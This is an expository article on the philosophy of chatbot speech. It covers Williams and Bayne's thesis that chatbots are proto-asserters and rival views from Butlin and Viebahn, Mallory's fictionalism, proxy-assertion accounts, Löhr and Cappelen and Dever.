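# Iwan Williams on chatbot assertion and AI honesty

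## Williams and Bayne's claim that chatbots partly assert

Iwan Williams is a philosopher of mind and of artificial intelligence. PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page lists a doctorate from Monash University in Melbourne and a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence. He and Tim Bayne of Monash have argued that chatbots meet some of the requirements for making assertions and meet others only to a degree.

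The argument draws on the theory of speech acts, which are things people do by saying something. A person who says "I promise to visit you" has made a promise and now owes a visit. Asserting is also a speech act, in which the speaker presents a claim as true. Suppose a woman at a bus stop tells a stranger that the last bus has gone. He starts walking, and ten minutes later the bus passes him. He has grounds for complaint against her, but he would have none if she had said the same sentence on a stage or to test a microphone. *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel 2022) explains that a speaker who asserts a claim commits herself to its truth. She can then be charged with error if the claim is false, and with something more serious if she had no grounds for it or was lying.

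Philosophers disagree about what makes a sentence an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their accounts into descriptive and normative ones. According to normative accounts, the practice of asserting cannot exist without norms. A chatbot might fit one kind of account well and the other badly, which is partly why it has been hard to settle whether chatbots assert.

### The Thesis of Chatbot Assertion

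Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, ask whether chatbots that run on large language models can assert. The Thesis of Chatbot Assertion, as they call it, holds that such chatbots are the kind of thing that can assert and that some of their present output is assertion. The thesis does not cover ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s. Williams and Bayne ultimately do not accept the thesis as it stands, but they give three reasons not to dismiss it.

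The first concerns function. After its initial training on text, a model produces likely continuations, which are accurate only incidentally. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further towards narrower goals. In *AI assertion* (2025), which was already circulating when Williams and Bayne wrote, Butlin and Viebahn hold that fine-tuning for correctness may give a model's outputs a "descriptive function", meaning that they serve to convey how things are. Williams and Bayne add that people keep using chatbots because the answers are informative often enough, so informing people helps explain why these systems continue to exist. Many theories hold that assertion aims at truth, and this function looks like a mechanical counterpart to that aim.

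Chatbots also switch between modes, such as telling stories and answering factual questions. A false boiling point counts as a "hallucination", but a false sentence in a story about dragons does not. Researchers who worry about hallucination therefore already assume that only some outputs present things as facts. Taken alone, this shows only how people talk about chatbots, and a defender of the make-believe view, such as Mallory (2023) in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, can explain that talk as part of a game.

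The third reason, from behaviour, is stronger. We expect people who assert something to defend it against reasonable challenges, give their grounds, avoid contradicting it a moment later and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported. By 2024, chatbots did all of this impressively, though imperfectly. Williams and Bayne say this behaviour makes a far stronger initial case for chatbots than anyone could make for a clock or a recorded message, but they do not infer from it that chatbots are speakers.

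### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Four objections to the thesis each hold that chatbots lack something assertion seems to require: beliefs and intentions, an understanding of one's words, a grasp of other minds, or the right relation to the norms of asserting. Williams and Bayne consider these objections serious, but they also find it unsatisfying to reject the thesis without explaining why it looks true. Their proposed solution starts with the case of children.

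A toddler who is asked what she did today may say "zoo!", and a parent will conclude that she went to the zoo. She seems to be doing much the same thing as her older brother does when he asserts something in a full sentence, just as she seems to be making a request when she says "book!" in the right setting. Yet all four objections apply to her too. She may reliably say "dino" at the right picture with only a thin and muddled idea of what a dinosaur is. Her sense of what other people know is still forming, and she cares little about her reputation as a source.

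Williams and Bayne think it more plausible that children acquire the capacities for assertion piecemeal, as they do with walking, than that they become asserters at a precise moment that is hard to find. A child who can take a few hesitant steps is not yet quite a walker, but it would be odd to class her with children who only crawl. Williams and Bayne call the corresponding stage in speech proto-assertion. A proto-asserter has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them in a limited and faltering way.

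Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to toddlers only to establish that there is a middle ground between full assertion and no assertion. They deny that chatbots are just like toddlers, or that the two fall short of full assertion in the same respects. They suspect that toddlers come closer to it, but they take no side on the question. Whether chatbots belong in the middle ground depends on how well each objection holds up.

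### Four objections, four partial answers

According to the understanding objection, early chatbots worked only with text and had no senses, so they could not grasp what "red" or "feathery" means, and nobody asserts what they do not understand. Williams and Bayne reply that concepts such as addition, gene or wrongness depend little on the senses. Grasping them largely requires sensitivity to what follows from what, which a language model may well have. They allow that a model could partly grasp even "red", as a blind person does. They also point to research that matches patterns inside models with structures in the world, and to newer systems that take in images and sound. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) offer more recent support in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that findings about the inner workings of models make the view that models merely imitate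 increasingly untenable, so long as a theory of understanding organises those findings. Their own theory distinguishes three tiers of understanding, which suits Williams and Bayne because it allows a system to have partial understanding.

According to the attitudes objection, assertion requires a mind that can believe and intend. A student who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to practise the pronunciation asserts nothing, and neither would ants that happened to trace the sentence in sand. An asserter need not believe the claim, since liars also assert, but must be able to believe or disbelieve it. Williams and Bayne reply that belief itself has borderline cases, such as those of animals, infants and people with delusions. They cite experiments suggesting that some of the models' internal states play part of the role of a belief and, more tentatively, of an intention. Magnus, Buccella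 and D'Cruz (2025), however, call themselves "less sanguine" about belief-like states in *Chatbot apologies*. They add that even if chatbots can assert, it does not follow that they can perform every speech act, because an apology requires beliefs about oneself and a standing to make amends.

The mentalizing objection concerns a speaker's ability to think about other minds. On Paul Grice's classic theory, a speaker intends the hearer to form a belief, intends the hearer to recognise that intention, and intends the recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for believing. These conditions are demanding for a chatbot, and they may be too demanding for human adults as well. Williams and Bayne cite work suggesting that ordinary conversation often relies on cruder shortcuts, and children under three arguably cannot meet the conditions at all. They suggest that some sensitivity to what the audience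 knows and needs may be enough for proto-assertion.

Williams and Bayne's evidence on this point is dated. Early studies made them hopeful that models could reason about what others believe, but more detailed studies from 2023 and 2024 found the ability brittle at best. Those models are several generations old, so we cannot infer from their failures how well a chatbot of late 2026 tracks its user's beliefs. The reply does not depend on this, because the objection loses much of its force if current models track beliefs reliably, and the point about children still applies if they do not. Even a perfect score would not settle the matter for a strict Gricean, since a model could reason well about minds in a test and still form none of Grice's nested intentions when it answers a question about train times.

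The last objection is about norms. Peter Pagin, a philosopher of language, compares assertion with chess, which nobody can play unless the rules are in force. This could mean that a speaker must understand the rules. Williams and Bayne reply that chatbots largely behave as the norms of assertion require, so they plausibly encode those norms implicitly, and that may be all the understanding a speaker needs. They place chatbots much nearer to adults than to toddlers in this respect. Butlin and Viebahn's different account of what puts the norms in force is harder to answer.

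### Sanctions and the self-calibrating thermometer

Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for the capacity to assert. A system's outputs must have descriptive functions, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. Models without fine-tuning fail the first requirement. Models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness, or for keeping to their sources, may meet it, but they fail the second.

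A sanction here is a loss of credibility, and Williams and Bayne report three conditions on it:

1. Those who deal with the speaker keep track of how credible it is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, so chatbots meet the first condition. Some may meet the second, because developers shape models with human ratings of their answers, and those ratings include judgements of credibility. Butlin and Viebahn think that current systems fail the third. They give no full theory of interests, but suggest that to have them a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some feature of itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that chatbots meet either requirement.

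Butlin and Viebahn defend the third condition with an imaginary thermometer. Users press a button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy, and it responds when they report errors. Still, it seems absurd to say that the thermometer asserts that it is 19 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it. Assertion must therefore require something more, and they say the asserter must have something to lose.

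The thermometer example is also a problem for Williams and Bayne's claim. They treat the chatbot's mixed record on the three conditions as a sign of proto-assertion. The thermometer has the same mixed record, and if it also counts as a proto-asserter, the category is nearly worthless. They reply that sanctions and function are only two items on a longer list.

| Feature | Self-calibrating thermometer | Toddler | Chatbot |
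|---|---|---|---|
| Output has the job of informing | Yes | Sometimes, as with "zoo!" | Yes, after suitable fine-tuning |
| Others track its credibility | Yes | Loosely | Yes |
| Responds to correction | Yes, by recalibrating | Yes, when a carer corrects a word | Yes, at least in training |
| Loses something when it loses credibility | No | Not in any robust sense | Probably not |
| Switches between kinds of speech | No | A little | A great deal |
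| Defends or explains its claims | No | Hardly | Often |
| Understands its words | No | In part | In part |
| Has belief-like or intention-like states | No | Some, of disputed standing | Probably some |

Williams and Bayne do not discuss whether toddlers defend what they say, so "hardly" is an inference from what two-year-olds are like, but the rest of the pattern is theirs. The thermometer gets no marks after the third row, while the toddler and the chatbot get partial marks further down. Williams and Bayne also say that if an engineer gave the thermometer the missing features one at a time, the intuition that it cannot even proto-assert would weaken, as their account predicts.

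This seems right as far as it goes, but taken literally, Williams and Bayne's definition makes anything with only some of the features of assertion a proto-asserter, and the thermometer has some. It is excluded only by a judgement that it has too few, or the wrong ones, and Williams and Bayne give no threshold or weights for making that judgement. The toddler's entry in the fourth row also matters, because if losing credibility is not robustly bad for a small child, the third condition cannot be what separates her from the thermometer. Defenders of the condition could consistently reply that she does not assert either, but they would then have to explain what she is doing when she says "zoo!".

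### Whether assertion can come in degrees

Green and Michel object to any middle category because they doubt that it makes sense to call something partly a speech act. They write that promising, asserting and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Green and Michel were responding to an earlier proposal by Nickel (2013), who argued in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* that language-generating machines count as speakers of a sort "to a substantial degree".

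They have a point about acts, since the woman at the bus stop either told the stranger that the bus had gone or did not. But a capacity can grow by degrees even if each exercise of it is all or nothing. A signature either binds or doesn't, for example, but the understanding that lets a person sign a contract develops over years of childhood. Williams and Bayne's claim is about the capacity. They treat proto-assertion as distinct from assertion, related to it roughly as toddling is to walking, so they are not committed to saying that "zoo!" is a fraction of an assertion.

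Part of the objection still stands. Children mature gradually, but the law fixes an age at which signatures bind, because the other party to a contract needs to know whether it is binding. A user who has acted on a chatbot's false answer similarly needs to know whether he has a complaint against the chatbot, and "partly" does not tell him. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green has since proposed a scale with distinct levels instead of a continuous one. He separates uttering words in a way that is sensitive to grammar, uttering them with a grasp of their meaning, and committing oneself to what they say. He argues that chatbots manage at least the first, and he is agnostic about the other two. When his scheme gives an answer, the answer is clear, but it might put a system that can defend a claim on the same level as one that merely forms good sentences.

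### The argument from cooperation

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that chatbots assert at all. He reserves the term "assertion" for passing on knowledge by giving one's word as part of a joint effort to find something out. This requires cooperation, which in turn requires what he calls discursive respect, which is a disposition to weigh the other person's conversational goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Anyone who benefits from this respect in a joint effort is obliged to return it, and is freeloading if they don't.

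Almotahari then argues from what people owe to chatbots. If I walk away while you are in the middle of a sentence, I owe you an explanation or an apology, but I owe a chatbot nothing if I close the browser while it is still writing. If the chatbot had shown me anything like respect, I would owe it some in return. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has no respect for me, and therefore cannot cooperate or assert.

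Perhaps the chatbot does adjust its answers to the user's goal, as its developers intended, but closing the browser wrongs nobody because it does the chatbot no harm. Almotahari anticipates this objection and replies that a state too thin to create obligations is not the one that matters in human conversation. He suggests that chatbots lack the right vulnerability, since slighting one cannot make it feel small. Like Butlin and Viebahn's third condition, his argument requires a speaker to have something at stake. Williams and Bayne can accept that chatbots lack this and count it as one missing feature among several. Almotahari also cites hallucination, quoting the observation that the training objective of language models makes no reference to factual correctness. That describes initial training better than the later fine-tuning for correctness that Butlin and Viebahn take into account.

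The two sides disagree less about children than they seem to. Almotahari grants that very young children assert in the everyday sense but denies that they do so in his technical sense, because adults manage their talk instead of holding them to the terms of a conversation. To that extent, they disagree only about the word "assert". Their substantive disagreement is about what chatbot speech resembles. Almotahari suggests animal signalling as a model, but a chatbot, unlike a macaque that gives an alarm call, will offer grounds for what it said when asked. The third objection depends on whether those grounds are real reasons.

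### Regularities and norms

The American philosopher Robert Brandom explains meaning through the practice of giving and asking for reasons. On this view, a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment, which they may or may not be entitled to and which rules out other claims. Brandom (2018) describes speakers as moving within a "space of reasons" when they talk. Following a rule also differs from behaving as if one followed it. For example, a parrot that always squawks at red things matches a pattern, but it isn't bound by any rule about the word "red".

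Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues against Williams and Bayne that proto-assertion presupposes partial sensitivity to norms of inference. He thinks chatbots are instead sensitive to statistical norms about which words go together, and that no degree of this amounts to even partial sensitivity to norms of inference. On his view, a toddler is developing towards assertion but a chatbot is not. He calls chatbot outputs "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions but don't carry the commitments.

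If Sambrotta is right, the table is wrong to credit chatbots with partly having certain features, because they only imitate those features. But that conclusion does not follow from Brandom's framework. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) use Brandom's theory of meaning to describe language models and find that several of its features match how such models work. Sambrotta also overstates the contrast between the two kinds of training. Children learn from people who treat their words as right or wrong, and models learn from human ratings in a somewhat similar way. He replies that such feedback still leaves a model with only statistical patterns, but a critic could describe the growth of a child's brain in similarly reductive terms, and it would not follow that the child grasps no norms.

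A better defence of Sambrotta's conclusion relies on facts outside the machine. In Brandom's theory, commitments are social statuses: a speaker has a commitment because others treat the speaker as having it. Schlangen (2025), a linguist at Potsdam who draws on Brandom, adds that nothing counts as a commitment unless breaking it can have consequences. By that standard, whether a chatbot has commitments depends on what users and institutions do when it turns out to be wrong, and whether any of the consequences fall on the chatbot. At present very few seem to, which again points to Butlin and Viebahn's third condition. But social statuses can change with social practice, and a speaker can have them partially, so this version of the charge leaves room for a middle category.

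### Whether the label explains anything

A sceptic may still suspect that "proto-assertion" only labels the puzzle. The list of features in Williams and Bayne's paper does seem to provide the explanation, and a reader could keep the list and drop the word. Marsili proposes something close to that in the abstract of a talk at the NOVA Institute of Philosophy in Lisbon. He argues that there are several conceptions of assertion and that machine utterances satisfy them to different degrees, which is why people feel pulled both ways. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, avoids the middle category differently, by making the answer relative to a framework. A talk at the AAP (2026) conference in Australia goes further still, rejecting the question of machine speech as not worth asking and proposing that people ask instead how to go on using the word "speaks".

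The label "proto-asserter" implies that intuitions about a machine will shift as engineers add features, as the augmented thermometer illustrates. It also makes the classification of chatbots depend on evidence, which Williams and Bayne acknowledge when they call it "hostage to empirical fortune". But the theory gives the features no weights, so it cannot be used to rank cases. For example, we cannot use it to decide whether a chatbot that explains its claims superbly but has nothing at stake is nearer to assertion than a two-year-old who explains poorly but has something at stake. The theory also does not specify who must answer for a proto-asserter's mistaken claims, though adults usually do so for toddlers.

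## Accounts on which the chatbot is not the speaker

On two rival accounts, a chatbot does not speak for itself, so there is no need to judge how much it understands or has at stake. Fictionalists hold that its users engage in make-believe, and defenders of proxy-assertion hold that a person or company speaks through it. Williams and Bayne reject both accounts, although either account might explain why chatbots seem to assert things.

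### Learning from a prop

Mallory starts from a conflict between philosophical theories of meaning and people's experience with chatbots. Most of these theories tie the meaning of an utterance to something about its speaker, such as an intention to communicate, a choice to follow the conventions of a language, or the right causal link to the things the words name. Chatbots seem to lack all of these, so the theories imply that their output is literally meaningless. Yet someone who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory wants to keep these theories while explaining how people treat chatbots and learn from them.

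Mallory's solution comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In a game of make-believe, players are to imagine certain things, and a prop is an object that helps determine what they are to imagine. If children agree that the carpet is lava, the real edges of the carpet determine where they can safely stand. An object can be a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose. An actor could use a banana as the knife that stabs Caesar, and Walton thinks we could enjoy a story spelled out by chance in the cracks of a rock. Mallory thinks a chatbot's text is a prop of this kind, and that users are to imagine that a character has said something.

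People often care mainly about the content of a game, as they do when they read a Sherlock Holmes story. But they can also use a game to learn about the prop or the world, which Walton calls prop-oriented make-believe. For example, you can tell someone where the town of Crotone is by saying it lies on the arch of the Italian boot. The pretence is informative because the real coastline is shaped like a boot.

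Mallory thinks that a chatbot's answers can be informative in a similar way. Suppose a user tells a friend, "Siri says the film is on at eight." On Mallory's view this is literally false, because Siri doesn't say anything. But the friend can identify that false assumption, set it aside, and work out what the sentence contributes to their question of when the film starts. Whether she should believe the answer depends on how the system produced it. People could play the same game with a Ouija board, but nothing connects its letters to cinema listings. Mallory therefore separates what chatbot text means from how far to trust it. This is an advantage of his view, because we can decide whether to rely on a chatbot's train times without first finding out whether it has intentions.

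Mallory's main argument is that the alternative to make-believe is to accuse users of delusion. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, made that accusation after his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to the program, which was playing a psychotherapist. She had watched him work on it for months. Mallory points out that if she had believed she was talking to an artificial person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He compares her to a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. This account of the secretary is persuasive, but delusion and make-believe are not the only options. A user today might think that a chatbot makes claims without thinking that it is a person, and if Williams and Bayne are even partly right, that user is neither pretending nor deluded.

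### Pretending without noticing

Joel Krueger and Tom Roberts, philosophers at the University of Exeter, argue that people can pretend without consciously imagining anything, so asking a chatbot for a train time could be pretence even though it doesn't feel like playing a game. It may be enough that people act as if something were true while knowing that it isn't, as when a shopper says "you're welcome" to a self-checkout machine. To explain why some users become so attached to chatbots, Krueger and Roberts suggest that people will invest more feeling in a chatbot the more they imagine it having a life between conversations, much as sitcom viewers imagine the characters carrying on with their lives between episodes.

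This version of fictionalism covers more of what users do, but it is harder to test. Someone who believes that a chatbot speaks and someone who pretends without noticing may thank it in the same words, so researchers would need other evidence to tell them apart.

Roberts points to one such difference in his later paper, *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026). According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he observes that people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, and don't worry that it is lonely while they are away. We would expect this if people treated the chatbot as a fictional character. He thinks chatbot characters still differ from those in novels, because users help to create them in conversation, and the fiction is partly about the user and mixes the imaginary with the real.

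Roberts also challenges realists, who treat a chatbot's fluency as evidence that it has a mind. He asks how a digital system could have states that seem to depend on a living body, such as feelings, perceptions and a sense of one's own internal condition. This challenge is stronger against chatbot emotions than against chatbot assertions, since stating a fact, such as the boiling point of water, doesn't obviously require a body. It would matter more to assertion if Butlin and Viebahn are right that an asserter must have something to lose.

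Users do not all behave as Roberts describes. Many grieved when the company behind the companion chatbot Replika disabled its erotic features, which fits fictionalism well enough, since viewers also mourn characters whom the writers kill off. But Krueger and Roberts also mention a man who worried that developers would leave behind his own Replika, which he had named Lily Rose, as an obsolete model. He seems to have thought that something was at stake for her. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, a study of people with AI companions, reports similar ambivalence. It treats make-believe as a helpful way to interpret some of what users said, such as the ironic distance with which one man, Tim, described his relationship. But someone who half believes could also speak ironically, so the irony gives fictionalism only weak support.

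### Chatbots and calculators

Williams and Bayne mainly object that fictionalism cannot mark a real difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Mallory's simplest case is a calculator. It has no intentions and nobody wrote its answers in advance, yet we read the marks on its screen as numerals and learn from them. On his view, a chatbot would just be a more effective prop. Williams and Bayne reply that chatbots come closer than calculators to human-like linguistic agency, "not just in appearance, but in substance".

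They attribute to Mallory the view that there is no "metaphysically robust" contrast between the two. He uses that phrase when comparing progress in chatbots with progress in video games. Modern game characters have deeper motives and more expressive faces than Pac-Man, but they are no more real. He could therefore answer the objection by saying that one prop can have far more complex internal workings than another without either of them speaking. He already separates whether a neural network represents anything from whether its text means anything. A parrot's brain may represent the world even if the parrot's words are meaningless.

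How well this answer works depends on how the inner states relate to the words. What a parrot's brain represents may have little to do with why it says "hello". But Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether statements were true. The researchers could make the models treat false statements as true by shifting that activity. If states like these help produce a chatbot's answers, the prop is richer in a way that matters for speech.

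Mallory could still insist that speech requires communicative intentions and that these patterns don't qualify. But he restricts his theory to existing systems and allows that future ones might have intentions and really speak. He therefore needs some account of machines that meet only some of the requirements, and make-believe gives them the same status as a calculator. Williams and Bayne also note that fictionalism is unattractive when applied to children. A parent who hears "zoo!" is not pretending that her daughter told her something, even if the toddler lacks the intentions that standard theories require.

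Mallory compares chatbots to scientific models, suggesting that make-believe can teach us about a chatbot's internal workings much as scientists learn about the world by imagining what a model prescribes. Williams and Bayne worry that if all scientific models are fictions in this sense, the distinction between literal and fictional speakers starts to disappear. For instance, a psychologist who models people as having beliefs would also be engaged in make-believe.

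A fictionalist can answer that studying something through a fiction doesn't make it fictional. Italy's coastline is real even when people picture it as a boot. On this view, people literally speak because they have the right intentions, which chatbots lack. But then the comparison with models doesn't show that chatbots are fictional speakers. The argument depends entirely on the theories of meaning that Mallory started with, and Williams and Bayne reply that chatbots may partly satisfy those theories' requirements.

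A more modest view avoids the calculator objection. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* explains that Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking of chatbots as playing roles, because this lets people use words like "belief" to understand chatbots' behaviour without taking those words literally. They avoid strong claims about whether chatbots really have minds, so their advice doesn't settle whether a chatbot ever asserts anything.

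### Pretending with the dead

In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin (2025) argue that fictionalism offers insights but does not resolve the ethical concerns about chatbots that emulate emotion, which include dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion. Their conclusion is plausible even if fictionalism describes users correctly, because a lonely person can depend on a character she knows to be invented, and a company can charge her to talk to it. Roberts himself warns that a friendly character may persuade users of things that are false or unethical.

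Williams also uses fictionalism in *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026), a paper on AI systems that simulate a dead person, written with Joshua Hatherley, Sandrine Schiller, Filippos Stamatiou, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard. Grief therapists already use an "empty chair" exercise, in which a patient speaks to the deceased as though they were present. Williams and his co-authors suggest that a therapist might first ask the patient to write a letter to the deceased, then use the empty chair, and later introduce an avatar, so that the sense of the dead person's presence grows in stages. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they also propose that patients could create an avatar as a form of art therapy. They consider five ethical objections and find none decisive, partly because a clinical setting reduces the risks, but they call for empirical research.

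This is consistent with rejecting fictionalism about chatbots in general, though the explanation that follows is an inference, not Williams's own. The patient pretends that her dead mother is speaking, which is false regardless of what chatbots can do. An actor who can make his own assertions can still play Caesar, and a proto-asserter could likewise serve as a prop in a game about somebody else. Williams and Bayne reject the stronger claim that a chatbot's apparent assertions are never more than make-believe.

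Simulations of the dead also raise a difficulty for Mallory's account of how people learn from the game. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a study at Fudan University in Shanghai of 26 people who had talked to such simulations for at least a month. One woman showed a photograph to a simulation of her grandmother, which responded with a story about a windy day and a scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the event or the chatbot had invented it. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion". The woman knew that she was not talking to her dead grandmother, but she could not tell which parts of the pretence were also true outside it.

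### Speaking through a machine

Nickel models proxy-assertion on a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She says the words, but the request is her father's, and he is responsible for it. If a chatbot is like the daughter, its output can include real assertions even if it has no beliefs or intentions, because the principal, the person or company behind it, is the one making them.

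Williams and Bayne object that a chatbot usually has no clear principal. Someone chose the words of the recorded announcement "Please mind the gap", and your brother wrote the text that Siri reads out to you. But nobody chose the sentences a chatbot generates when asked about chemistry. Green and Michel offer a more convincing case, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses what it produces. It is much harder to find anyone who endorses everything a general-purpose chatbot writes. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that defenders of the account may accept this narrower scope.

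Their other objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, applies even to the police department. Someone who reads out another person's script is merely a conduit for that person's assertion. A spokesperson who is free to choose her words also makes assertions of her own about what her employer thinks, and people can blame her if she gets it wrong. Nickel's daughter might be in the same position if the shopkeeper asked which kind of flour her father wanted and she had to work it out. If chatbots are conduits, they are no different in this respect from talking clocks, a result that Arora, another defender of proxy-assertion, accepts. If they are more like spokespeople, they need the understanding and attitudes that the account was supposed to make unnecessary.

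A defender could accept that chatbots are conduits and add that a conduit can be of any complexity. On this view, a fine issued by a department's system is the department's own act because the department gave the system that authority. This seems right for fines but less so for assertions, since it is odd to say that a department has asserted a sentence that nobody there has considered. The department might still be liable for the sentence without having asserted it, just as an owner can be liable for a dog's bite.

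### Who answers for a false answer

Suppose a rail company's chatbot gives a passenger 23:40 as the time of the last train, and he arrives to find it left an hour earlier. On the proxy account, the company has told him something false, and he can hold the company answerable. If he had asked a general-purpose chatbot, Green and Michel would have him complain to the people or company that designed it, while Nickel allows that ultimate responsibility may lie "with nobody at all".

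Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxy accounts cannot fully explain who is answerable. If I tell you something false, I owe an apology or an excuse to you, not to the public at large. He imagines Alexa 2.0, a future version of Amazon's assistant that keeps learning from its owner after purchase. If you order chocolate through it and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But suppose you tell it to turn on the oven at six and come home to cold food. The technicians find no fault, and the manual warned that the device would make mistakes while learning. Löhr concludes that neither Amazon nor any human is responsible for this failure. We must then either broaden our concept of responsibility to include chatbots, which he prefers, or deny that they speak, which he thinks would leave us unable to describe what they do.

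The oven example relies heavily on the manual. A company that sells a device it knows will make mistakes, and encourages people to rely on it, has arguably accepted responsibility for some of those mistakes. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) similarly argues that AI companies are morally responsible for harm that results from using a chatbot, even if they can't perfectly control its outputs, because they retain some control after release and can monitor how people use it. Löhr could accept this and still maintain that compensating someone for harm is different from owing them an explanation for a particular remark. But his claim that we would have no way to describe chatbots is too strong, because a fictionalist can say that Alexa made a promise within the game.

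On Mallory's view, nobody has told the passenger anything. Mallory compares chatbots to instruments, which suggests that the passenger should treat the wrong time like a wrong reading from a thermometer. The passenger could complain to whoever built or installed the system, though he might be partly to blame if he had good reason not to rely on it. That may be enough if he only wants the cost of a taxi, but on this view no one has broken their word to him.

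## Cappelen and Dever on what AI systems mean and believe

The philosophers of language Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that a chatbot speaks for itself and has beliefs and intentions. Fictionalists and defenders of proxy-assertion deny that it speaks for itself. Cappelen and Dever reached their view over two books, using a different method in the second.

### Meaning outside the speaker's head

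Their first book relies on externalism, the view that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on causes and uses outside her head. Saul Kripke's best-known examples concern names. A woman whose only belief about the logician Kurt Gödel is false can still talk about Gödel, because she got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to him.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply this idea to machines. They imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a network of 10 layers with 128 artificial neurons in each, but nothing in the arithmetic shows that the number is about credit. Programmers had given the network millions of old cases, and it adjusted itself until its scores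 came close to those of human assessors. With different training data, the same program might have learned to estimate people's political affiliation. For an externalist, the training history is part of what gives the number its meaning.

Cappelen and Dever add that existing externalist theories rely too much on features specific to humans. Kripke, for instance, thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. A network may have no such intention, so a theory that covers machines needs a more abstract condition, which training could satisfy.

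Cappelen and Dever expected the same approach to work for assertion. They called current theories "parochial" and "too anthropocentric", Williams and Bayne report, and predicted that theorists who abstracted from human speakers would find a notion of assertion that fits machine learning systems. If they were right, the four objections to chatbot assertion might only describe how humans make assertions.

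Williams and Bayne reply that somebody must first work out this more abstract theory and then show that it beats existing ones by standards both sides accept. They say Cappelen and Dever did neither. The demand is reasonable, because there is no natural point at which to stop abstracting. A theory that drops understanding, intentions and interests might count a chatbot as an asserter, but it might also count the self-calibrating thermometer. Still, Williams and Bayne do little to show that existing theories are free of human bias. They say they are not convinced of the charge and leave a full evaluation for another occasion.

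### From answers to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, no longer think that we need a theory of how words connect to the world before we can say that a chatbot talks about Paris. They start from what they take to be plain observations and argue as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. If we ask it for the capital of France, it tells us that it is Paris.
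2. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
3. Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something also believes it.
4. Answering is a speech act and therefore an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
5. Anything with intentions has goals, and anything that can choose actions to suit its goals and answers to suit questions can reason.

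They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, which asserts, believes, desires and plans. They call this the Whole Hog Thesis.

Cappelen and Dever's links between mental states are claims about evidence, not definitions. Seeing Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is good evidence that he is the murderer, though he could be innocent. Correct answers are evidence of knowledge in the same way, which is why teachers set exams. Cappelen and Dever are therefore not troubled by stories such as John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and understands none of them. The story shows that answers can mislead us about understanding, but it doesn't show that chatbots' answers do.

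The argument depends mostly on its opening observation, which Cappelen and Dever defend by pointing out that we rarely go wrong about minds. We don't mistake a pavement for something with beliefs, for example, and they would put our reliability well above 99%. They add that we don't need a theory of understanding to recognise it. A biologist can find frogs without knowing what makes something a frog, and we can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having her chat with people who do.

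But we built up that record when almost nothing without a mind could hold a conversation. It is little guide to how well we do once things without minds might converse fluently. Cappelen and Dever reply to a version of this worry that people readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. However, a writer can simply decide that a fictional creature has a mind, so readers who agree cannot be wrong. Nobody can decide this for chatbots, and there is no agreed test that would reveal a mistake.

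### Loose talk and pretence

Cappelen and Dever argue that people mean it literally when they say that a chatbot answered them. Their test is how a speaker responds when challenged. A man who says that his refrigerator is angry with him will admit that he only meant the ice machine keeps turning off. But if he says that ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London, and a friend asks whether it really tells people things, he will say yes and describe the directions. We can also say that Simon answered our question and so did Claude, which would be odd if "answered" were literal for Simon and loose for Claude.

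Cappelen and Dever argue against Mallory's make-believe view on similar grounds. Make-believe takes effort, so people eventually stop, and players can change the rules. If someone eats a banana that is standing in for a dagger, the players have to decide what has happened to the dagger. Chatbot users never negotiate over what an unexpected sentence counts as.

The point about rules is weaker than the refrigerator test, because readers of a Sherlock Holmes story can't change what Holmes said either. Krueger and Roberts would add that people can pretend without noticing. But the refrigerator test shows only that people mean what they say about chatbots. A mother who says that her toddler told her about the zoo won't take it back, yet Williams and Bayne think the child only partly asserts. Sincere talk of chatbots telling and answering therefore fits Williams and Bayne's view as well as it fits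 the Whole Hog Thesis.

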